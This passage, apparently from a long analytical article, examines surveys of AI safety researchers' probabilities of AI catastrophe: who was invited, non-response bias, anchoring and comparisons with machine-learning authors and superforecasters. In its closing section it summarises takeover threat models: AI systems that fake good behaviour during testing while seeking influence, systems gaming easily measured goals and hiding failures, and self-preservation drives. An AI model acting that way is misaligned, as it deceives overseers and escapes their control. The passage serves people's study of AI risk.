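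No change of wording in the surveys of AI specialists had nearly as large an effect as that, but none of those surveys tried the same thing. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents may be influenced in a similar way. They expect technical training to offer some protection, and they note that people who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with improbable events, gave higher rather than lower probabilities. The median across the extinction questions was 9% for those who had thought about the question "a lot" or "a great deal" and 5% for those who had thought about it little. This is weak reassurance, since people who already fear a risk are also more likely to think about it.

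The finding applies mostly to low answers. Seeing example odds might substantially change the answer of a safety researcher who says 2% or 5%, but one who says 50% is not trying to express a tiny probability. The researchers who give low answers determine whether the field's median is 10% or much smaller.

### Whether the numbers express beliefs

Many respondents to Bensinger's survey were unsure of their figures. One listed the disasters that the first question might cover and admitted they didn't really know what probability to assign to them. Respondents to the 2020 survey also rated their confidence low when they divided the risk among scenarios.

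Some critics go further and deny that the numbers express credences at all. In an online discussion of the surveys, one argued that most machine-learning researchers hold no belief about how likely extinction is. According to this critic, they distrust long theoretical arguments that lack direct evidence, so they don't consider extinction in ordinary life. They will give a number if asked, but it has no stable connection with what they believe or do. This would explain why so many of them state a 10% chance of disaster and carry on working as before.

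In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Katja Grace responds to the related objection that nobody has a sound technical basis for such forecasts. She accepts that the forecasts are probably unreliable, but argues that even rough guesses are enough to disprove a claim people had often made, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She adds that guessing is unavoidable, because a government deciding whether to regulate a technology or speed it up is already guessing what it will do. Without trustworthy models, she prefers the stated guesses of many informed people to the unstated guesses of a few officials.

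Grace's reply justifies asking the question, but it does not show that respondents hold the beliefs they report. Nor do the similar medians across wordings, since people with no view might answer 5% or 10% every time. Asking the same people the same question a month later would be more informative, as would checking whether their answers to related questions are consistent. Most respondents passed an easy consistency test on questions about when AI would reach various milestones. Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 of the 2,752 respondents because they gave an event a lower probability of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible.

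The critic's argument is also weaker when applied to safety researchers. The 2020 organisers tried to invite only people who had taken the time to form their own views on existential risk from AI. Several of Bensinger's respondents could explain why they would answer 38% on one reading of a question and 56% on another, which suggests that they have beliefs about the subject, even if their estimates are not accurate to the percentage point.

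## Who is asked and who replies

No register of AI safety researchers exists, so each survey's organisers had to decide how to find them. Some recruited through particular organisations. Others wrote to people who had published papers, polled the guests at an event, or posted on a forum. Opinion varies between workplaces, as the gap between MIRI and OpenAI staff in Bensinger's survey suggests, so a survey's result depends partly on how many people it reaches at each.

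### Where the organisers looked

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to researchers at about a dozen organisations and to independent researchers those organisations recommended. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* lists university centres, non-profit groups and a funder among the organisations, but no companies that build AI.

Bensinger's survey went to more people from AI companies. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the funder Open Philanthropy passed the survey on to colleagues who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work. He had planned to survey only technical researchers and leave out Open Philanthropy, but the safety researcher Rohin Shah persuaded him to include it, along with people who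 work on strategy and forecasting.

Bensinger guessed that the 2020 survey's sampling frame contained more people who had carefully worked out a probability of catastrophe but mainly studied something else, such as biosecurity. He expected his own survey's frame to contain more people who worked on alignment every day but hadn't thought much about forecasting the risk.

The figure of 117 invitations is approximate. According to *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, one contact gave a number from memory. Another shared the survey widely and thought that five to eight of the recipients might not belong. At OpenAI, the link went to a Slack channel of 85 people with a request that only those who fitted the description reply, and the contact guessed how many of the 85 fitted it. Leaving out eight doubtful recipients would raise the response rate from 38% to 40%, but the OpenAI guess could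 be off by more than eight people.

AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers!*, the open call on LessWrong, promised a $40 donation to an AI safety organisation for every alignment researcher who completed the form. When a reader asked whether that included someone who had only taken an introductory course, the team encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to take part, since the form would record how involved each person was. The later results post, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, defined an eligible respondent as a researcher with current grant funding. Its list of donations covers 93 of about 125 people. The others may have had no grant or replied after 9 March, when the company stopped donating for new responses.

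For the IAPS survey, O'Brien and colleagues started with the publications they had cited as examples of each research area, and selected each publication's first author and some co-authors. They added other specialists found through literature searches and recommendations. They invited 470 people four days before Christmas 2024 and sent three reminders in January. In February they wrote to another 45 people in areas with few replies. Because the list of areas determined whom they invited, a researcher whose topic was missing from it was less likely to be invited, and anyone who was invited could not rate that topic.

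The Summit organisers have not said how many people attended or how many filled in the survey. They published the answers of the 59 respondents who agreed to publication, and acknowledged that this introduces bias, as does surveying only attendees.

| Survey | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Limits that the replies set on the median of everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios survey | 135 | 75 | 56% | Between the 8th and the 68th of the 75 answers |
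| Bensinger survey | About 117 | 44 | About 38% | None |
| AE Studio survey | No list | About 125 | Does not exist | None |
| IAPS survey | 515 | 53 | 10% | None |
| Summit survey | Not published | 59 who agreed to publication | Not published | Unknown |

The IAPS survey's 10% response rate may be a slight overestimate. O'Brien and colleagues think some recipients may have forwarded the survey to people who were not on the list, in which case fewer than 53 of the 515 people on it replied. They compare their rate with the 15% that the Expert Survey on Progress in AI achieved among machine-learning researchers.

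The five samples also overlap. The 2020 and 2021 surveys both invited people from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy, and the same person could have answered several of the surveys. Agreement between the surveys is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between five separate groups would be.

### How far the missing replies could move a median

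The last column of the table comes from a worst-case calculation. In 2020, 75 of the 135 people invited replied. If all 135 had replied, the median would have been the 68th-lowest answer. If the 60 who did not reply would all have given lower figures than anyone who did, they would fill the first 60 places, and the median would be the 8th-lowest of the 75 actual answers. If they would all have given higher figures, the median would be the 68th-lowest actual answer. The median for all 135 must lie between these two answers.

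The limits are wide because they exclude only about a tenth of the answers at each end. Converting them to percentages would require the full list of answers, which the team has not published. The calculation also assumes that all 75 respondents answered the question.

Survey replies can limit what the median answer of everyone invited could be only if more than half of them reply. In Bensinger's survey, 44 people replied and 73 did not. If all 73 had answered 1%, the median of the whole group would have been 1%, and if they had all answered 99%, it would have been 99%. The IAPS survey has the same problem, with 53 replies and 462 people who did not reply.

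Bensinger published the individual answers to his survey, so it is possible to calculate how different the 73 non-respondents would have to be from the respondents to change the result. For the median among all 117 people to be 10% or less, at least 59 of them would have to answer 10% or less. On the first question, 16 of the 44 respondents (36%) did, so another 43 of the 73 non-respondents (59%) would have had to do the same.

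| Change in the median of all 117 | Share of respondents who gave such an answer | Share of non-respondents needed |
|---|---|---|
| First question: from 20% to 10% or less | 37% | 59% |
| First question: from 20% to 50% or more | 26% | 66% |
| Second question: from 30% to 10% or less | 21% | 68% |
| Second question: from 30% to 50% or more | 42% | 56% |

On the second question, the median for everyone invited could have been 50% if the people who didn't reply were moderately more pessimistic than those who did, but it could have been 10% only if they were far more optimistic. On the first question, the two differences needed are closer in size, and a median of 10% would have taken a smaller difference than a median of 50%.

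If people who reply differ in their views from those who don't, the direction of the difference is unknown. Astral Codex Ten points out that people with little patience for speculation might have ignored earlier surveys of AI experts because they thought the subject stupid. That is less likely among people who work on AI safety, but they may ignore a survey for other reasons, such as lack of time or a belief that probabilities of catastrophe mean nothing, and these reasons need not be linked to optimism or pessimism. Bensinger suspected that his survey drew in more people who were busy or not very interested in the topic than the 2020 survey did, because it was much shorter.

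### Indirect evidence about who replied

Bensinger made two checks. The first compared response rates by invitation date. Counting only respondents who named an employer, about 30% of people invited on 3 or 4 May replied, compared with 29% of those invited on 10 May and 28% of those invited between 15 and 17 May. People who had three weeks to answer were hardly more likely to reply than people who had about ten days, which suggests that short notice was not the main reason people didn't reply. The comparison doesn't show whether those who didn't respond held different views.

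The rates of 28% to 30% cannot cover everyone invited, because only 27 respondents named an employer, and 27 out of 117 is 23%. Leaving out a group that no respondent named as an employer, such as DeepMind, would explain the difference.

The other check concerned MIRI, where Bensinger worked. Its staff were 17 of the 117 people invited (15%) and 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer (19%). A 15% share of those 27 would have been about four people, so one extra is well within chance. This check is limited because another 17 respondents named no employer. MIRI's response rate could be anywhere from 29%, which is below the survey's average, if none of them worked there, to 100% if they included all 12 remaining MIRI staff. These 17 respondents had a median of 35% on the second question, much closer to the 26% among respondents who named other employers than to the 70% among MIRI staff,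 so it is unlikely that most of them worked at MIRI.

The AE Studio survey has no invitation list to compare its respondents with, and one reader who had given up on the form halfway through doubted its sample. The reader found the form long, had no interest in some of the compulsory questions, and thought many people would be wary of a little-known company new to the field. The reader expected the respondents to be junior, less involved, and likely to put a low value on their time. The team answered that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. The form took around 15 minutes, so a $40 donation worked out to about $160 an hour.

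These figures make it unlikely that most respondents were hobbyists, but they don't show that senior researchers replied as readily as junior ones. Although 18% of the sample said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, the reader objected that such organisations can be small and informal. The team also published the names of the organisations that respondents had chosen to disclose. The list includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, but not MIRI or Google DeepMind, and it doesn't include the number of respondents from each organisation.

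Another commenter noted that MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers under experienced mentors, had four men for every woman among its trainees in the winter of 2023–24 and twelve for every woman among its mentors. The ratio in the AE Studio survey was almost nine to one. This is weak evidence that the respondents were not mostly trainees, because the sex ratio could differ for many other reasons. The AE Studio team reported that applying stricter criteria for who counted as an alignment researcher made no statistical difference to its main results. This eases the concern that unqualified respondents skewed the results, but they could still be skewed if well-qualified researchers chose not to respond.

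O'Brien and colleagues spread their invitations fairly evenly across research categories, but some categories produced far fewer replies, which left many areas with only a handful of ratings. Of the 43 respondents who described themselves, roughly half were academics, 84% specialised in machine learning or computer science, and 7% worked mainly on public policy. The team thought that having so many machine-learning academics might have skewed the results towards topics popular in that discipline. They could not check whether respondents favoured their own areas, because the survey was anonymous.

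### Selection before the invitation

Even if every safety researcher replied to a survey, they would not represent everyone who has studied AI risk, because people's opinions about the risk affect whether they join the field. Suppose that 1,000 people study the arguments, and 800 conclude that the chance of catastrophe is 2% while 200 conclude that it is 30%. If one in 40 of the first group and one in four of the second take jobs in AI safety, the field will have 20 people who say 2% and 50 who say 30%. A survey of all 70 would find a median of 30%, although the median among the original 1,000 is 2%.

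The Summit organisers made this point about their own results, noting that attendees had probably already concluded that existential risks deserved dedicated attention. A commenter added that the same selection affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects it in 2090 has less reason to work on its dangers now, so safety researchers' forecasts will tend to be early. The commenter also said that people who worry about AI's current harms but do not think AGI is close often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend an event about existential security.

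The 30% in the example accurately describes what safety researchers think, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because the way people entered the field would have produced a high median whether or not the worried group was right.

The worried group may still be right despite this selection. The 200 may have understood the arguments better than the 800, in which case the field's median would be the better guide. The 2025 survey of a broader group of AI experts found the least concern among those who knew least about AI safety. This does not settle the matter, because learning about the subject may make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it. A study could separate these explanations by recording people's estimates before they had read much about AI risk, then following them as some joined the field and others did not.

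### Who was at the Summit

The organisers of the February 2026 survey described their respondents as "leaders and key thinkers in the x-risk and AI safety communities". Several commenters disputed this description. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit separately from its larger public conferences.

A commenter named Jan wrote that the guest list strongly favoured one cluster of ideas, which he associated with effective altruism and with two shared workplaces, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He guessed that this cluster accounts for about 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He mainly objected that the organisers invited people partly because they shared these ideas, gave them memos by some of the cluster's most prominent members, polled them, and then presented the result as what the field's leaders believed. Widely read memos had argued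 for more work on AI-enabled takeovers by humans, the area where attendees most wanted more effort.

One of the organisers accepted part of this, agreeing that some talks and several popular memos had stressed the danger of human takeover, and that some people had answered the survey after reading them. But the organisers had recommended particular memos only at the start, and soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Some of the recommended memos did worse in the voting than others, while memos about the risks from aligned AI did very well. The organiser did not have the full data, but also thought it likely that many people had answered before reading any memos, and that many had formed a view long before the event.

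The votes are weak evidence on this point because attendees would have voted for the takeover memos whether they already agreed with them or came to agree after reading them. Knowing when each person completed the survey would be more informative, because the organisers could then compare early answers with late ones. They have not published such a comparison.

The organiser also agreed that the guests were selected for their views, as one would expect at an event about existential risk. Another commenter thought that this missed Jan's point, since several groups that care about existential risk do not belong to the cluster he described. The commenter listed five:

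- people close to MIRI
- the Pause AI movement, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems
- academic machine-learning researchers
- people who study how many AI systems and institutions interact
- people close to Anthropic, who tend to be more favourable to competing at the frontier

Someone who had attended replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

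It is hard to tell how a fuller guest list would have changed the median probability of 25%. MIRI staff gave much higher figures than other respondents in 2021, so including more of them would probably have raised the median. Including more academics might have lowered it, if they resembled machine-learning researchers in general. Jan's objection is therefore a reason to distrust the 25% as a figure for the whole field, but not a reason to think it too high or too low. The objection is stronger against the answers about where effort should go, because the memos argued for particular answers to that question.

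The commenter who listed the five groups was more concerned about the word "leaders". The commenter thought that only a few people in each group shape its thinking, and that surveying a gathering as large as the Summit averages their answers with those of many others. The commenter suggested judging the guest list by whether it included each group's sharpest critics of the prevailing view, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky for MIRI, and guessed that the Summit would do moderately well. Outsiders cannot apply this test to the survey because the organisers published the answers without names.

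### Social pressure and anchoring

People who do reply may adjust their answers to suit whoever is asking. Some of Bensinger's respondents knew his own view of the risk, and some had followed the forum argument that led to his survey, which he warned could also have influenced them. Readers of that argument had seen several numbers, and people tend to shift their own estimates towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. Bensinger could also see who had given which answer, since he removed respondents' names before publishing the spreadsheet. AE Studio and the IAPS team collected answers anonymously.

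The maintainer of the database of published estimates doubted that these influences were strong enough to explain why Bensinger's figures were so high, and would not have predicted such a large effect. But the maintainer could find no better explanation than several small effects acting together.

Other pressures push answers down. The respondent who felt uneasy about reporting 65% in the 2020 survey gave that figure anyway, believing the survey to be anonymous. The same person described two conversations with people who seemed likely to be put off by talk of powerful AI arriving soon. This respondent noticed only afterwards that the probabilities they had given for it arriving within ten years were unusually low. Anonymity helps respondents who are afraid of looking foolish, but it may help less when they lower a number without noticing.

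Bensinger gave further reasons why pessimists might publish fewer estimates than optimists. People whose views are far from the usual assumption that life will go on much as before can expect to be challenged and asked to justify themselves more often, so they may prefer to say nothing. If the first people to publish happen to be optimists, this may also encourage other optimists to publish and discourage pessimists.

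Researchers also have a stake in the answer. The database's maintainer, who had worked on AI risk and expected to do so again, admitted that high estimates made that work look more important.

The respondent who had given 65% suggested another reason the 2020 answers might be low. That survey seemed to have gone to a broader group, and people with less expertise tend to defer to what they take to be the expert consensus. If experts tone down their estimates in public, those people will report figures that are too low, even in an anonymous survey.

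AE Studio's results show that researchers can misjudge the consensus. Most of its respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues generally would. A respondent who deferred to this supposed consensus would have moved towards a view that most respondents did not hold.

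## How safety researchers' answers compare with those of other groups

Safety researchers generally give a higher probability of catastrophe than machine-learning researchers do, and a much higher one than professional forecasters do. The size of these gaps depends heavily on which surveys one compares.

| Group and date | What the question covered | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers, Summit survey, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, whatever the cause | 25% |
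| Safety researchers, scenarios survey, August 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% |
| Machine-learning authors, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances, at any time | 10% |
| Machine-learning authors, October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances, at any time | 5% |
| Machine-learning authors, October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances, within 100 years | 5% |
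| Existential-risk experts, 2022 tournament | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

The Summit question is most similar to the machine-learning question with a 100-year limit. About three-quarters of the Summit attendees answered 14% or more, whereas 41% of the machine-learning authors answered 10% or more. Some of that difference may be because the Summit question covered a wider range of causes. On almost identical questions about losing control of AI in 2023, the median was 70% among Conjecture's 23 respondents and 10% among the machine-learning authors. The smallest difference is between safety researchers in 2020 and machine-learning authors in December 2024. Both groups had a median of 10%, and their means were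 23% and 18%, respectively.

### Machine-learning authors

For the 2022 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, AI Impacts contacted a random half of the authors at two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and contacted every author it could find. The NeurIPS and ICML authors gave answers very similar to those of the full sample, so the wider sample probably does not explain differences between the rounds.

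Grace and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, and the median for the worst category was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, even though the year by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved up from 2060 to 2047. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

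AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general extinction question. The median had been 5% a year earlier. Because 47% had already answered 10% or more in 2023, a shift of a few percentage points was enough to double the median. Across all three versions of the question, the share answering at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to about 51% in 2024.

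The team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%). After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published and cannot reflect the events of 2026.

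In the fourth round of the AI Impacts survey, respondents were asked what speed of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic; 34% chose faster progress, 34% slower, and 29% the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. AI Impacts did not offer stopping as an option, so comparing the two results does not show whether opinion changed.

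The groups are much closer on whether safety research deserves more attention. The share of machine-learning authors who wanted society to prioritise it more was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, also found 68%, using a broad description of AI safety that included making systems more robust and trustworthy. Respondents could want more research because they put the chance of extinction at 5%, or only because they worry about unreliable products.

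### Whether worried researchers were keener to reply

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts reached in 2023 replied, so the 5% median could be too high if researchers who fear AI were more likely to take part. The team tried to prevent this by describing the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. It also ran a pilot that offered $50 to one group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, and the team then extended the offer to everyone.

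In 2023, 95% of the people who began the survey finished it. As a worst case, Katja Grace supposes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that those who dropped out were the least concerned 5%, and that the least concerned 5% of those who remained skipped the later extinction question. The true medians would then lie at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, and the answer at both percentiles is still 5%. This is less reassuring for the 2022 survey, which only 73% finished.

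Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey but answered nothing. They saw at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. Grace thinks many of them left before reaching that page.

The team also compared the people who replied with those who did not. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so their lower response rate would have pulled the median down.

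Grace's strongest evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and whose median was also 5%. People with a professional interest in AI risk are unlikely to describe themselves this way, so an influx of safety researchers cannot have produced the headline figure.

That check is less informative about sceptics who did not respond. Among respondents, 42% put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%. The median for everyone invited would fall below 5% if about 52% of non-respondents would have done the same, which is only ten percentage points more. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions, a figure she considers too high. If all of those people would have answered below 5% and the other non-respondents resembled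 the respondents, the share of non-respondents below 5% would be 48%, just short of the 52% needed.

### The criticism of framing and funding

Scientific American's article on the 2023 round argued that the survey's framing exaggerates apocalyptic risks. It also reported that critics of effective altruism complain that speculation about the far future distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

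Grace's *FAQ* answers part of this criticism. Half of the respondents considered everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, even as an example, and the extinction question had several wordings. Neither point answers the objection that asking about extinction at all gives the subject prominence. That objection is about what people should study and discuss, so rewording the question would not settle it.

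Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both also support work on AI safety, funded the survey. Grace agrees that it is reasonable to ask about a survey's funding. She replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please any particular funder, and that much of the money goes to respondents. She adds that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then introduce bias to suit the funders. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the team biased the results. Funders can still influence which subjects researchers survey, though. For example, a funder with other interests might have paid for 11 questions about jobs.

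### Forecasters

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. According to Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among 15 people who studied existential risk in general.

The question covered extinction only. Someone who expects AI to leave people alive but powerless would give a low answer to it and a high one to the Summit organisers. This probably explains part of the gap between 0.38% and 25%, but it cannot explain all of it, because the 15 existential-risk experts answered the same question as the superforecasters and gave a median more than 12 times as high. With so few experts, that median is imprecise, but its 95% interval of 1.9% to 14% is still well above the superforecasters'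 0.10% to 0.75%.

The institute's later panel is evidence against the general explanation that superforecasters give low probabilities of catastrophe because they expect slow progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected an AI model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert and nine years earlier than the public. These forecasts date from spring 2026, so they may not reflect what the tournament's superforecasters believed in 2022. But they show that forecasters who don't study AI for a living can expect faster progress than experts do.

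Short-range forecasts like these can help show whose judgment deserves trust. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the institute measures the panel's accuracy over time. A good record on software tasks would be some evidence of skill, but predicting how fast AI improves is a different problem from predicting whether people can keep control of it.

### Field's survey of AI experts

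For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field wrote to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. The 9% who were safety researchers came mainly from a fellowship in Cambridge that had also supported the study. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with AGI defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

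| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
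| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differ least over the idea that advanced AI might try to preserve itself, which is central to arguments for AI risk. They differ much more over whether people could simply switch off a misbehaving system. An academic can therefore accept that AI might try to preserve itself and still think the danger is manageable.

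The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated these statements. Field also warns that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. His survey is more useful for showing which beliefs people tend to hold together than for measuring how common those beliefs are.

Field found that respondents fell into two clusters. Those who saw future AI as a controllable tool tended to think the risks were overstated, to trust that AI could be switched off, and to want AGI sooner. Those who saw it as an agent that might escape control expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and wanted more caution.

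### Knowledge or selection

One explanation for the gap is that safety researchers know the arguments better. If so, people should become more worried as they study the subject, even if they start out sceptical. The other explanation is that people who are already worried are more likely to join the field. In that case, most safety researchers would have given high probabilities of catastrophe before they joined, and sceptics who studied the arguments for some other reason would mostly stay sceptical.

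Field tested familiarity with four ideas from safety research. The share of respondents who knew each at least fairly well was:

- 47% for the alignment problem
- 23% for scalable oversight
- 21% for instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on
- 8% for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed

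Field's abstract says that 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results show that 37% knew at least a little about it. The other 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it.

People who knew less about instrumental convergence tended to agree more that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was weak (r = −0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, where 15% of the people who knew the concept at least fairly well thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

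Safety researchers contribute to these patterns. They know the vocabulary because of their jobs, and their average of 1.29 means that none of the seven could have agreed with the statement about the off switch. If all seven were in the group familiar with scalable oversight, excluding them would raise the share of that group who agreed from 15% to a little over 20%. Part of the apparent effect of knowledge would then be a difference between professions.

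Knowing the safety literature is not the same as being an expert in AI generally. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning itself, including technical topics such as Markov random fields. A sceptic could therefore argue that people worry less once they understand how the systems work.

A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether reading the safety literature makes researchers worried or whether worried researchers are more likely to read it. Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers have read the literature, and that 24 of those 40 are worried, compared with 12 of the other 60. Perhaps only 20 of the 100 were worried at the start, 40 people picked at random read the literature, and it persuaded 16 of them. The survey would produce the same figures if 36 were worried all along and nobody changed their mind, but two-thirds of the worried people read the literature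 and only a quarter of the others did.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has the same limitation. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had not. Even if thinking about it caused the whole difference, 9% is still well below the medians in the Bensinger and Summit surveys. However, having thought a lot about a subject is a poor measure of knowing its literature, and 9% is close to the 10% from the 2020 survey.

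### What happens when people meet the arguments

Field avoided this problem by randomly assigning each respondent one of four texts, so respondents did not choose what they read. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI misuse that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no statistically significant effect.

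This is only mild evidence against the knowledge explanation. The texts took less than five minutes to read, and few people revise their view of a whole subject in that time. Just 87 people continued to the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and a sample that small would reveal only a large effect.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI. The concerned participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They worked together to find questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. By the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

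Few participants seem to have changed their minds. This counts against the view that sceptics doubt the risk only because nobody had explained the arguments to them, and equally against the view that safety researchers worry because they have never met a capable critic. It fits the selection explanation better, since people seem to have brought their views with them. But the organisers had chosen participants for their disagreement, and people with settled opinions may be harder to persuade than a student new to the subject.

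Even the best of the shared questions would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of twenty. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such harm might come and whether it would count as an existential catastrophe. In a survey that asks only for a probability by 2100, this would look like a disagreement about whether AI is dangerous.

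## How the 2020 survey divided the risk among scenarios

Researchers who give the same probability of an AI catastrophe may expect different kinds of catastrophe. In the scenarios survey of August 2020, respondents imagined that an AI catastrophe had happened and divided 100% among its possible causes, which were five named scenarios and "other". Clarke, Carlier and Schuett picked the five scenarios most prominent in earlier discussions of AI risk, and asked respondents not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

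### The five scenarios

The team named one scenario "Superintelligence" after a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom. In this scenario, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of taking over the world, and the future then contains very little of what people value. Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why the change could be quick. Systems slightly more capable than people might speed up the development of their successors. Alternatively, a system far beyond any human might need only five times as much computing power as one of average human ability.

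Two more scenarios come from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). In one, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence will try to score well because people give more responsibility to systems that perform. From the outside, it looks like a system that simply does its job, and testing for good behaviour may even favour the systems that are best at faking it. The systems become dangerous once society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together, because they then have little more to gain from cooperating. Christiano expects the collapse to begin during a crisis such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In the survey's description, humans end up extinct or permanently without influence over the future.

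In Christiano's other scenario, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about. For example, reported crimes are easier to count than actual crimes, so a system built to reduce the number of reports might suppress complaints or hide police failures. Similar systems would run companies and advise legislators, producing good figures while what they were supposed to measure got worse. People would correct the early failures by choosing better measures, but eventually this would become too complicated for them. There is no sudden collapse in this scenario, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

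The last two scenarios involve people doing harm on purpose. One is war between humans. AI might cause such a war by tempting a country to attack while it has a military lead, or by undermining nuclear deterrence. The other is misuse outside such a war, such as terrorists using AI to design a weapon or a dictatorship using it to crush dissent permanently.

### No clear favourite

The median share was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario, and 20% for "other". The means were 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". The team also added up each respondent's shares for the three scenarios about misaligned AI (superintelligence, influence-seeking systems and easily measured goals), and the median total was 50%. About half of respondents therefore thought something else was at least as likely to have been the cause.

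Astral Codex Ten called it surprising that war and misuse did not rank higher. Even if the more speculative scenarios are right about where AI is heading, people could destroy the world with less advanced systems first. One possible explanation is that respondents had to say what caused an existential catastrophe, and most disasters fall short of that. A nuclear war could kill billions of people and still leave survivors who eventually rebuild. A respondent could therefore think a terrible war much more likely than an AI takeover and still give war a smaller share of the risk.

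Respondents tended to worry slightly more about the scenarios closest to their own work. People in policy gave more weight to war and misuse, and people in technical research gave more to misalignment. Astral Codex Ten estimated the difference as roughly 10% versus 15%, based on graphs that were hard to read. A gap of that size would hardly change the averages. If policy people had made up two-thirds of the sample instead of one-third, the average for a scenario they rated at 15% and everyone else rated at 10% would have risen by less than two percentage points.

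### Why similar medians do not mean agreement

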